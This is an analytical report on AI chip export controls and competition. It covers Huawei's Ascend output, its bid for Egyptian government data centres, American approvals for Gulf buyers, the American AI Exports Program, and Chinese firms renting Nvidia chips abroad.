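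Training is harder because one faulty routine can stop the whole cluster. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. They still could not complete a training run, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. An earlier Epoch AI article describes the software around Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable".

Some later evidence is more favourable. The Chinese delivery company Meituan has reported training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. Even if the report is accurate, Meituan had a large engineering staff and 25 times as many chips as Huawei offered Egypt.

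Egypt launched Karnak, a national language model, in February 2026. Its weights would work on Nvidia or Huawei chips, but the software that trains and serves it might need adapting if Egypt switched from one to the other. An early foreign buyer of Huawei's Ascend chips would also depend heavily on Huawei's own engineers for help, whereas Nvidia's customers can hire from a worldwide pool of CUDA programmers.

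### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish its chip output. The most detailed estimate for 2026 is Epoch AI's, which starts from the supply of memory because memory is the scarcest component. Epoch AI estimated how much of each kind of memory Huawei could get, matched it to the chips that can use it, and added up the results.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
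| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old foreign stock, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT but less than half its memory bandwidth. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a request, when the chip processes the whole request at once and bandwidth matters less.

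Huawei will make an estimated 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from about 800,000 in 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. Those chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Within the estimate's error range, the share could be as high as 6%.

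The split between chips is less certain than the total. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative because it inferred the amount from unusual revenue at two memory distributors. A report reposted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, puts the production goal for the 950DT at about 100,000, a third of Epoch AI's figure. The lower number would matter to foreign buyers because the 950DT is the chip Huawei has offered them.

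SemiAnalysis used a different method and reached nearly the same total for 2025. According to The Decoder, it estimated 805,000 chips, up from 507,000 in 2024, by counting the processors that Huawei had in stock or could have made. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its figures for Chinese memory production from SemiAnalysis.

The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours keeping American controls, goes further and argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers, because a hundred times Huawei's 880,000 would be equivalent to 88 million H100s, close to everything Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei is far behind by either estimate, but on Epoch AI's numbers a thirteenfold increase would bring it to half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

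### What holds production back

One limit on Huawei is that American controls keep the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, therefore has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. Its best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with the 224 million that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will fit for Nvidia's next chips.

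For two years Huawei got round this limit by buying about $500 million of silicon wafers from TSMC through another company, in breach of American controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei built up a stock of 2.9 million processors, enough for about 1.45 million 910C chips, which use two each. (The origin of these parts also strengthens the legal argument behind the American warning about using the 910C.) In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months, and thought SMIC would have enough capacity to take over by then.

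High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, then became the tighter limit. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron dominate the market, and American rules have restricted sales to China since December 2024. In the months before that, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

After that, Huawei depends on smuggling and on CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory in volume. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its capacity for this memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would still be equivalent to only about 1 million H100s in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. This estimate excludes chips with slower memory,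 such as the 950PR, so Huawei's total could be much higher.

More memory would solve only part of Huawei's problem. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's, because each of its chips does much less with the memory it has. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

### Huawei's own data centre at Horinger

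Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, shows what the company can build when it has priority access to its own chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of the site based largely on satellite images. AI chips give off far more heat than ordinary servers, so the researchers used the cooling equipment on each building to estimate how much power the machines inside could draw. They then calculated the computing power from that estimate and the efficiency of the chips available at the time.

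Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus had 170 megawatts of power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026, at a cost of $6.4 billion. A year earlier, it had the equivalent of only 19,000. Epoch AI thinks the campus uses 910B and 910C chips, and expects a building full of Ascend 950s to open there in early 2028.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that the campus has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. This makes China look less likely to match the largest American sites. For a government in Africa, it is more useful to know that Huawei has built and run AI data centres far larger than any it has offered abroad, so engineering is not what stops it from exporting a cluster of 2,000 chips.

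According to the study, Huawei took about two years on average to get a Horinger building from its first walls to full operation. Huawei promised Egypt a working system in 12 months, which is plausible only because the system is small enough to fit into part of an existing building.

### Chinese customers and the Chinese state

China is short of Ascend chips, so every chip Huawei exports leaves one fewer for customers at home. In June 2026 Huawei won a $1.7 billion order from China Telecom, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. At $20,000 each, the 2,008 chips it offered Egypt would bring in about $40 million. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips this year, so money is unlikely to be its main reason for exporting.

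On 21 September 2026, less than four weeks after news of the Egyptian bid, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put its plans to sell the chips worldwide on hold. The American limits of November on renting chips abroad have probably raised Chinese demand for Huawei's chips further, because developers that lose access to rented Nvidia chips have few other alternatives. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) includes the limits among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors.

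The Ascend 950 rental service that Huawei opened to foreign customers in November is consistent with the September report, because Huawei keeps the chips it rents out and can reassign them to Chinese customers when the contracts end.

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, would let the government stop AI chip exports altogether. It covers goods with both civilian and military uses and anything else that bears on national security, and it allows temporary controls of up to two years on goods not yet on a control list. Exporters must also apply for a licence if they know, or should know, that a sale could endanger national security. Beijing has announced no specific control on AI chips, but it has used the law on rare earths, so it would almost certainly use it on chips if it wanted to restrict them.

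Huawei may not need to supply AI data centres abroad. Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their foreign operations, and it wants domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of the country's demand, according to Tom's Hardware. This policy reserves Chinese chips for China and leaves Chinese companies' foreign data centres to run on American ones. But American rules now largely block Chinese companies from getting American chips for those data centres. Alibaba, for example, cannot easily get Nvidia chips for Dubai, and using Huawei's Ascend chips there would mean competing for them with its own data centres in Hangzhou.

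Beijing still has reasons to allow some chip exports. A working Ascend cluster in a foreign ministry would be good publicity, and Huawei became the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment partly by starting with small orders in markets that its rivals neglected. Exporting a few thousand chips a year would barely reduce the supply for Chinese developers, but exporting tens of thousands would noticeably reduce it while the 950DT is so scarce. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei has advertised a "SuperCluster" with 524 exaflops of 8-bit computing power for training. At one petaflop per 950DT, one such cluster would need about 524,000 chips, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make of that model in all of 2026.

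### The offers of 2025 and the Malaysian announcement

Huawei began approaching buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia in 2025, with a couple of thousand chips on offer. It proposed only the 910B, its second-best model, because it was making too few 910Cs. None of these approaches led to a completed sale. The Gulf buyers were negotiating for large numbers of Nvidia's newest chips at the time, so a small number of older Huawei chips had little appeal.

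In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei's chips, with 3,000 of them in place by 2026. The White House objected, and her office withdrew the remarks within a day or so. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The investment ministry said the country was committed to "full compliance with all applicable export control laws" and also had a sovereign right to make its own policies.

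This episode is weak evidence of Huawei's reach, since Huawei itself denied a sale. The Malaysian government's quick retreat suggests that it took American objections seriously, but without a signed contract nobody can say whether it gave up a real project or corrected a premature announcement.

Huawei has also promoted the 950 series in South Korea, and the head of its Latin American cloud business has said the company is studying sales there. There are no known orders from either place.

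### Egypt's tender

Huawei's bid in Egypt is the best-documented attempt so far. Egypt's government invited offers for AI data centres, and Bloomberg obtained Huawei's 102-page proposal in August 2026. Huawei offered 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for a cloud for training AI models and another 600 chips for two clusters to run them. The 600 could be either 950-series chips or the older 910B.

The data centres were for military, surveillance and other public uses. Huawei's partner was iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that has been on the American Entity List since 2019. Besides hardware, the offer included software, such as a system for recognising people and vehicles.

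If all the chips are 950DTs, each with a TPP of 8,000, the bid comes to this, with each figure rounded separately:

| Part of the bid | Chips | Total TPP | In H100s | In B200s | In B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cloud | 1,408 | 11,264,000 | 711 | 313 | 209 |
| Two inference clusters | 600 | 4,800,000 | 303 | 133 | 89 |
| Whole bid | 2,008 | 16,064,000 | 1,015 | 446 | 297 |

If the inference clusters use 910Bs, the total falls to about 15 million TPP, equivalent to 948 H100s. The Next Web's summary of the Bloomberg report compares the bid to a few hundred top Nvidia processors, which is consistent with the last two columns.

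The bid is for a small project. Horinger has 80 times as much computing power. The proposed training cloud falls slightly below BIS's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for rentals to Chinese companies.

The training cloud would still be useful to Egypt. It could repeat DeepSeek's V3 run in a little over five months if it worked as efficiently as the original Nvidia cluster, or in almost eleven months if Huawei's software used the hardware only half as efficiently. It would make more sense for a ministry to fine-tune a good open model on Egyptian Arabic and government documents, which would take much less time.

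Electricity would not be a serious obstacle at this size. Epoch AI's projections for the Ascend 950 building at Horinger imply about 1.8 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the servers and network, so 2,008 chips would draw around 3.6 megawatts. H100s with the same total computing power would draw about 1.3 megawatts, a difference of roughly 20,000 megawatt-hours a year. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the price Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions in 2025, the extra electricity would cost about $1.1 million a year. Egyptian prices differ, but even at twice that rate the extra cost would be small compared with $40 million for the chips. A 200-megawatt site would be much harder to power in a country with a long-standing energy shortage.

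Money may matter more than any of these specifications. theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target* argues that an American bid in dollars cannot compete without cheap finance, because Egypt owes more than $165 billion abroad and has an expanded currency-swap arrangement with China. The firm sells advice on such purchases. Its point about Egypt's finances is sound, but it does not give the price or loan terms of Huawei's bid, and nobody outside the negotiations knows whether that bid was cheap.

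### What happened after the bid

No public document shows that Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft submitted the rival offer the State Department wanted from them. Microsoft declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Nvidia and AMD did not reply.

Xi Jinping's visit to Cairo, which began on 1 September, produced no concrete agreement on AI, according to AFP's *Egypt moves to build $1 bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech* (2026). The visit was the obvious occasion for either government to announce a Huawei contract. The day after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindy, met what state media called a "US consortium of data centre developers", without naming its members.

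The Nvidia-based data centre that Egypt announced soon afterwards is a venture of three companies, which signed their agreement on 8 September. Vodafone Business will sell the cloud services and find corporate customers. Cassava Technologies, Nvidia's main partner in Africa, will run the site and rent out the chips, and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric will build it and supply the power (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*). They plan to start with 20 megawatts for $200 million and expand to 200 megawatts for a total of $1 billion, according to w.media's *Egyptian data center venture targets US$ 1 billion investment* (2026).

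Lee presents this venture as the outcome of the contest between Huawei and the United States. The timing makes that tempting, but the two projects differ in several ways:

- Huawei bid to build data centres for the government. The venture is a private business that will sell to companies, though its partners call it "sovereign" and may well want ministries as customers.
- Huawei offered a finished system in 12 months. The venture's first phase will last three years.
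- Of the three companies the State Department approached, only Nvidia has a part in the venture, as a supplier. None of the three partners is American.

By early December 2026, neither Egypt nor Huawei had announced the result of the tender, and no news report had named a winner. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) reported in late August that the government had not chosen one. Egypt may still be deciding, may have dropped the project, or may have awarded it without announcing it, as governments often do with military systems. The Egyptian regulator has also licensed a third project, a $400 million data centre by the local company Hassan Allam, which has no known connection with the tender. Telecompaper's *Egypt signs USD 400 mln data centre deal with Hassan Allam* describes it as a site for hosting and cloud services.

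The Nvidia-based venture has also not said how many AI chips it will install. If all 20 megawatts of the first phase powered Nvidia's GB200 racks, at 145 kilowatts each, it could run about 138 racks, holding nearly 10,000 chips. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $400 million, twice the budget for the whole phase. The later figures leave a wider gap. The Egyptian partners give $1 billion for 200 megawatts, while Horinger has cost $6.4 billion for 170. The partners' budget must therefore cover mostly buildings and power, and either the venture will install few chips or somebody else will pay for them. The venture will also need American licences before it can receive any controlled chips.

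Egypt had two plans for AI chips in December 2026 and no confirmed delivery under either. Choosing Nvidia for the commercial site would not stop Egypt from choosing Huawei for the government one, and 2,008 chips would still be a small order. But Huawei might not fill it after putting its foreign sales on hold. It could offer Egypt its rented Ascend service instead, but if the machines are in China, the service would suit a company testing a chatbot much better than a government that wants to search its national population database.

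## Whether American limits push buyers towards Chinese suppliers

No buyer in the Middle East or Africa is publicly known to have switched to Chinese AI chips because the United States refused or delayed American ones. The best-documented buyer, G42 in Abu Dhabi, gave up Chinese equipment to get American chips. But G42 was rich and had good reason to expect approval, and Huawei had few chips to sell. G42's choice is therefore weak evidence of what a poorer country would do after a firm refusal.

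### The claim and the evidence it needs

Supporters of freer sales argue that a country that is refused American chips, or has to wait for them, will buy Chinese ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99% of the American chip industry's revenue, asked the government to rethink the Diffusion Rule, warning that it would end up "pushing foreign customers to opt for alternative compute ecosystems", even less advanced ones.

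This is a claim about cause and effect, so a Chinese sale is not enough to prove it. A case supports the claim if four things are true:

1. The buyer wanted American AI chips and could pay for them.
2. An American limit stopped or delayed the purchase, or came with conditions that the buyer rejected.
3. The buyer then bought or rented Chinese AI chips for the same work.
4. Nothing else, such as a lower price or a cheap loan, explains the choice.

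A buyer who is refused American chips can also wait, rent them in another country or make do with fewer. In each case, Nvidia may lose a sale without Huawei gaining one.

The association's evidence was thin. It cited two newspaper stories, one about Alibaba offering more AI models abroad and the other about Huawei's Arabic model and its data centre in Egypt. Both are about Chinese companies expanding, which they might have done whatever the American rules were.

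Its comments also contain a subtler version of the argument, that complicated rules make the United States look like an unreliable supplier. This could affect even buyers who have never been refused. After the reversals over the Diffusion Rule, a ministry planning a system it will use for ten years might reasonably want a second supplier. This version is more plausible than the simple one but harder to test, because buyers rarely give this reason in public.

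The association also wanted controls to reflect a verifiable assessment of whether comparable foreign products are available in sufficient quantities. This is a sensible test, and at present it weakens the displacement argument for large orders, because Huawei produces much less than Nvidia. The argument is stronger for an order of a few thousand chips, which Huawei could fill if it chose to.

### Purchases that the controls cannot explain

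Many Chinese projects in the region are too old to be a reaction to American chip controls. The state data centres in Kenya and Senegal and Alibaba's Saudi venture all predate November 2023, when BIS's licence requirement for the Gulf and Egypt took effect. According to Lee, Huawei signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia in 2020 to develop Arabic-language AI. It signed a wider agreement on cloud computing and AI during Xi Jinping's visit in December 2022, according to El Kadi.

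Kenya and Senegal are also useful for comparison because their companies could buy American AI chips without a licence even after 2023. If the licence requirement pushed buyers towards Huawei, the company's chip sales should have grown faster in Egypt and the Gulf than in Kenya, Senegal or Nigeria. Nobody can measure that difference yet because no exports of Huawei's Ascend chips to either group have been confirmed.

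American limits have most clearly pushed buyers towards Chinese suppliers in China itself, where companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips bought more of Huawei's. But Beijing was also pressing those companies to buy Chinese chips, and Huawei could support them with its own engineers in its home market. Neither would be true for a bank in Cairo.

### G42 gives up Chinese equipment

G42 comes closest to a real test. It had worked with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, and from November 2023 it needed American licences for AI chips. Within weeks it said it was removing Chinese equipment, rather than moving closer to Huawei as the displacement argument would predict. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* notes that Microsoft announced later that year that it would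 invest $1.5 billion in G42.

The order of events suggests that the threat of losing American chips pushed G42 away from Chinese suppliers. But the licence requirement was only part of the pressure. Members of Congress were also calling for an investigation of G42's ties to China, and Microsoft's investment was a reward for choosing the American side. An outright refusal to license chips, with no investment and no prospect of approval, might have had a different effect. The evidence that G42 removed the Chinese equipment comes largely from the company itself.

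G42 then waited until November 2025 for its own large approval, two years after the licence requirement took effect. During that wait, no Gulf buyer is known to have bought any of the couple of thousand 910B chips Huawei was offering. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 2,000 of those chips equal about 230 of Nvidia's B300s, the processors in its GB300 systems.

Waiting became easier for G42 after May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the American and Emirati governments presented a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus as the largest such project outside the United States. G42 therefore knew for the last six months of its wait that the White House wanted the sale to happen.

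### What the Gulf buyers have received

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Counting each as one B300 gives this total for each company:

- TPP: 35,000 × 54,000 = 1.89 billion
- In H100s: 1.89 billion ÷ 15,832 = about 119,000

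One approval covers more than twice the 790 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire country over three years. The two approvals together equal roughly a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Huawei could not have supplied the same amount without severely cutting supply to its customers in China.

An authorisation allows a sale but does not show that any chips have arrived. The table compares the approvals with what the companies have reported since.

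| Buyer | Authorised or agreed | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G42, UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent | Two buildings finished for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus; no total for chips delivered |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s or the equivalent | AMD systems serving customers; Nvidia systems due to follow from the fourth quarter |
| QAI, Qatar | Up to 100,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Deal announced on 23 November 2026 |
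| American companies in Qatar | Up to 200,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Same deal |

The main project in the UAE is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building on the campus for OpenAI and Oracle to run. In October 2026 G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating within the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has since finished the two buildings and begun testing them before normal use.

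The later phases may look different. The UAE is replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target, according to a Reuters report summarised in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). This change could slow the project, so a delay in Abu Dhabi would not by itself show that American export controls are holding the UAE back.

Humain's first confirmed large systems use AMD's MI355X chips. They began serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" in August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia capacity, or about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the first of these chips were due in the fourth quarter and a newer generation in 2027. It is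 unclear how many of the 27,000 count towards the 35,000 that the Commerce Department authorised.

Humain's figures work out at about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would use about 109 megawatts, a little more than half the capacity of the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. Chips for the remaining capacity would need other approvals, such as licences for the American companies that use the campus.

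### The conditions and who checks them

The U.S. Department of Commerce has published the conditions only in outline. G42 and Humain must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". For Qatar, the department lists rules on physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks, and compares them to those in earlier deals in the region, so G42 and Humain probably work under similar terms.

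Physical-access rules control who can enter the building and handle the chips, so that nobody can take them out and ship them to China. Remote-access rules control who can log in. The know-your-customer rule requires an operator to find out which company is really renting the machines and who owns it.

BIS monitors compliance in all three countries. The public announcements mention no outside inspector, no schedule of visits and no penalty. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that BIS had the resources to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The association wanted the rule withdrawn, but its doubt is reasonable, and BIS has since taken on the Gulf deals and the new limits on renting.

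BIS has not published inspection results for G42 or Humain, so outsiders could not easily tell full compliance from a breach that BIS had dealt with privately. The suspected diversion that has had the most public attention involves Megaspeed and Jensen Huang. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule on renting as the first policy response to it. The case is not evidence of how G42 and Humain behave, but both companies now have to follow the rule.

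Conditions could also push buyers towards Huawei if meeting them costs too much. Three Gulf governments have accepted them so far. For an operator, the main cost is probably lost business from large Chinese customers. Humain has limited that loss by selling to a large American customer. The unnamed customer will take 50 of Humain's 84 new megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A smaller operator without such a customer would find the conditions more expensive.

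The UAE also paid for access through investment in the United States. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, welcomed the approval and cited Emirati investment in American data centres, energy systems and chip factories. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy" and describes the two approvals as a precedent for later deals. Few African governments could follow that precedent if it requires investing billions of dollars in the United States.

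### Saudi Arabia buys from both sides

Saudi Arabia uses Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent for ordinary cloud services and American companies for most of its known AI computing. Humain's partners include the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Cisco, Amazon, Microsoft, Adobe and xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

The Chinese companies mostly sell different things from American suppliers, so these sales do not displace American ones. Saudi Arabia also has reasons unrelated to chips to stay on good terms with China. Saudi Arabia supplied 17% of China's imported crude oil in 2023, worth about $53.8 billion, according to El Kadi. Huawei also offered to build phone apps for the pilgrimage to Mecca when the Saudi government wanted them. A faster American export licence would not have changed the oil trade or Huawei's offer.

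Saudi Arabia is also a test of the opposite claim, that selling American chips keeps Chinese companies out. After the Commerce Department approved chip exports to Humain in November 2025, ByteDance's BytePlus announced a Riyadh cloud region and Tencent expanded its existing one. American AI chips did not drive Chinese cloud services out of the market. They may have reduced demand for Chinese AI chips, but this is hard to judge because Huawei had so few to offer.

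### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf agreements are deals between governments. For other buyers, the administration has the full-stack packages of the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department now calls the American SI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules for the first round.

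A full package has five layers. A hospital system in Ghana, for example, would get:

1. Chips, servers, storage and networks, or cloud services that provide them
2. Tools for collecting and labelling its medical data
3. An AI model
4. Security for the model and the systems around it
5. An application for doctors, such as one that drafts patient notes

Each group needs an American lead company with its main place of business in the United States and no foreign parent. Other foreign companies can join, but Chinese companies and any under majority Chinese ownership cannot. The ban also covers open models from Chinese developers, so a ministry cannot get one of DeepSeek's free models through these groups. A group's hardware meets the requirement for American content if at least 51% of its value comes from the United States.

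An exception allows foreign "national champions" to supply the largest share of the hardware layer or provide the model, but only in their home countries and only if the Commerce Department agrees that this serves the American national interest. Humain might qualify for a project in Riyadh but not for one in Nairobi.

A chosen group gets help from American diplomats, faster review of its export licence applications and priority when officials refer it to federal lenders. Applicants can request any type of finance named in President Trump's order, but the programme only makes referrals, and each lender applies its own standards. The rules guarantee neither finance nor a licence.

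The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counts 78 applications from American companies by the deadline of 30 June. Officials had expected a third as many and worried about having too few staff, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Under the published timetable, even the last applicants should have had an answer by about 19 September. The department named its first 33 groups eight weeks later, on 16 November. The programme was meant to keep buyers from turning to Huawei, and delays like this are supposedly one reason they do.

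Salesforce, an American software company, leads one of the 33. Its package combines its cloud platform with data tools, AI models and software agents, according to Stan. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Winter-Levy and Tawil had this kind of business in mind when they warned against approving deals that companies would make anyway.

None of the 33 groups appears to have signed a customer in the Middle East or Africa through the programme yet. That is not surprising after three weeks, especially as groups in the first round did not need a buyer. A second round, for single deals, opened on 30 November. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, groups in that round need to cover only the layers the deal requires. This should suit a government that wants a small data centre and already has its own software.

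### Money and power south of the Sahara

In March 2025 Cassava Technologies, the African company that will run the Nvidia site in Egypt, announced that it would install Nvidia chips in South Africa that year and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. It planned to begin with about 3,000 chips in South Africa. Only the Egyptian site needs an American licence for ordinary purchases, so faster licensing would not help the other four.

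Financing matters much more. Suppose an operator borrows $120 million to buy 3,000 chips at $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a B300, and repays the loan in equal yearly instalments over five years.

| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Total interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the usual rate on a Chinese concessional loan | $25.5 million | $7 million |
| 7%, what Kenya paid on the cheaper of its 2019 bonds | $29.3 million | $26 million |
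| 15%, an example of an expensive commercial loan | $35.8 million | $59 million |

An operator that can borrow only at 15% would need a 29% discount on the chips to match the yearly payment on the 2% loan. A Chinese bid with a cheap loan could therefore win even if American chips were available immediately at a fair price, and an observer who saw only the result might wrongly blame export controls.

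Electricity is the other obstacle. At Humain's 3.1 kilowatts per chip, 3,000 chips need about 9.3 megawatts of continuous power. If power cuts stop them a fifth of the time, each hour of useful computing costs 25% more, because the loan payments continue while the chips are idle. Generators avoid the interruptions but add the cost of fuel. Chinese chips would not solve this problem, because Huawei's use more electricity for the same work.

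The American programme could help with finance, but that is also where its commitments are smallest. Its application form treats energy and fibre connections as optional. Cassava could join a group but not lead one, and the exception for national champions would not suit a company that operates in many countries. A buyer in Nairobi or Lagos does not have to queue for a licence, so a loan guarantee or a contribution to a power plant would be worth far more to it than priority in that queue.

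### Using a Huawei offer to bargain

Critics of the displacement argument reply that buyers use Huawei's offers to get better terms from the United States, as Egypt may have done with its tender. If so, Huawei's bids alone don't show that American companies lost sales, because a buyer can use a bid to negotiate without accepting it.

The export programme may encourage buyers to threaten to turn to Chinese suppliers. A proposal generally has a stronger case under the programme's rules if the buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a rival such as China. Even an energy or health minister who prefers Nvidia therefore has good reason to invite a bid from Huawei, and a country with no Chinese offer may have to wait longer for American attention.

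The bargaining explanation is compatible with the displacement argument, because a threat to buy from Huawei works only if American officials believe it. If Huawei could never deliver, they would have little reason to improve their offer. Huawei's decision in September to pause foreign chip sales made the threat less convincing, although buyers can still cite its new rental service as an alternative. Signed memoranda and leaked proposals fit both explanations, so a delivery of Ascend chips would be much better evidence that a buyer meant to switch.

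The cases so far also don't show how a rich buyer responds to a final refusal, because the United States eventually approved chip sales to G42 and Humain. While they waited, Huawei had few chips to sell, and from May 2025 BIS was warning that using its Ascend chips could break American law. Buyers may have wanted to switch to Huawei but been unable or afraid to. If so, the lack of switching would still be a reason not to loosen controls now, but it would be less reassuring about 2028, when Huawei may have more chips and buyers may take the warning less seriously.

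Egypt could provide a better test because it still needs American licences for its Nvidia-based data centre. If BIS refuses those licences or delays them for a year, the same customers then move to Ascend chips, and neither a lower price nor a Chinese loan explains the move, Egypt would be the first case in the region to meet all four conditions.

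## What Chinese companies gain by renting American chips abroad

Chinese AI developers that rent abroad get faster chips than Huawei makes, and more of them than they can buy at home. Until 19 November 2026, such rentals were also legal for ordinary commercial work. The best-documented rentals are in South-East Asia and Japan. The evidence for the Gulf is mainly reports that Chinese companies were looking for capacity, and there is little evidence for Africa.

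### Why a developer in Shanghai rents in Malaysia

Chinese companies rent American chips abroad mainly because good chips are scarce in China. Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, interviews the Asia bureau chief of the news site The Information, who says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, now have more money than they can spend on the compute available to them. A company in that position can wait for Huawei to supply chips, hope for a licence to import H200s, or rent better chips in another country.

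Tencent's deal in Japan shows how much a single rental can add. Its 15,000 B200s have a total processing performance (TPP) of 540 million. Tencent would need 67,500 of Huawei's new 950DTs to match that at home, about a fifth of all that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If the rented cluster worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's did, it could repeat the training of V3 in three and a half days:

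- Computing power in H100s: 540,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 34,108
- Training time: 2,790,000 chip-hours ÷ 34,108 = 82 hours

In practice it would take longer, because one job rarely uses so many chips efficiently. But a developer with a cluster this size can also try many ideas before committing to one, which a company with 757 H100s cannot do.

Tencent is paying $1.2 billion in rent, or $80,000 per chip. That is twice the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes a B300 costs, but rent normally also covers the building, electricity, network and staff. If the contract lasts five years, the rent is about $1.83 per chip-hour.

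Chinese companies can also rent chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not restrict. Tan thinks they usually prefer third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily on American soil, though little is known about Chinese companies' use of American data centres.

### How the finished model gets home

A Shanghai developer might sign a long contract with a Malaysian cloud company, which uses the contract to get a bank loan and buys servers that Dell or Supermicro has built around Nvidia's chips. The cloud company keeps the servers in its own building or in rented space. Local technicians replace broken parts, while the developer's engineers run the software remotely from Shanghai. Tan reports that Chinese customers in South-East Asia have reserved much of the planned capacity for five to seven years, which makes these customers attractive to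 operators with loans to repay.

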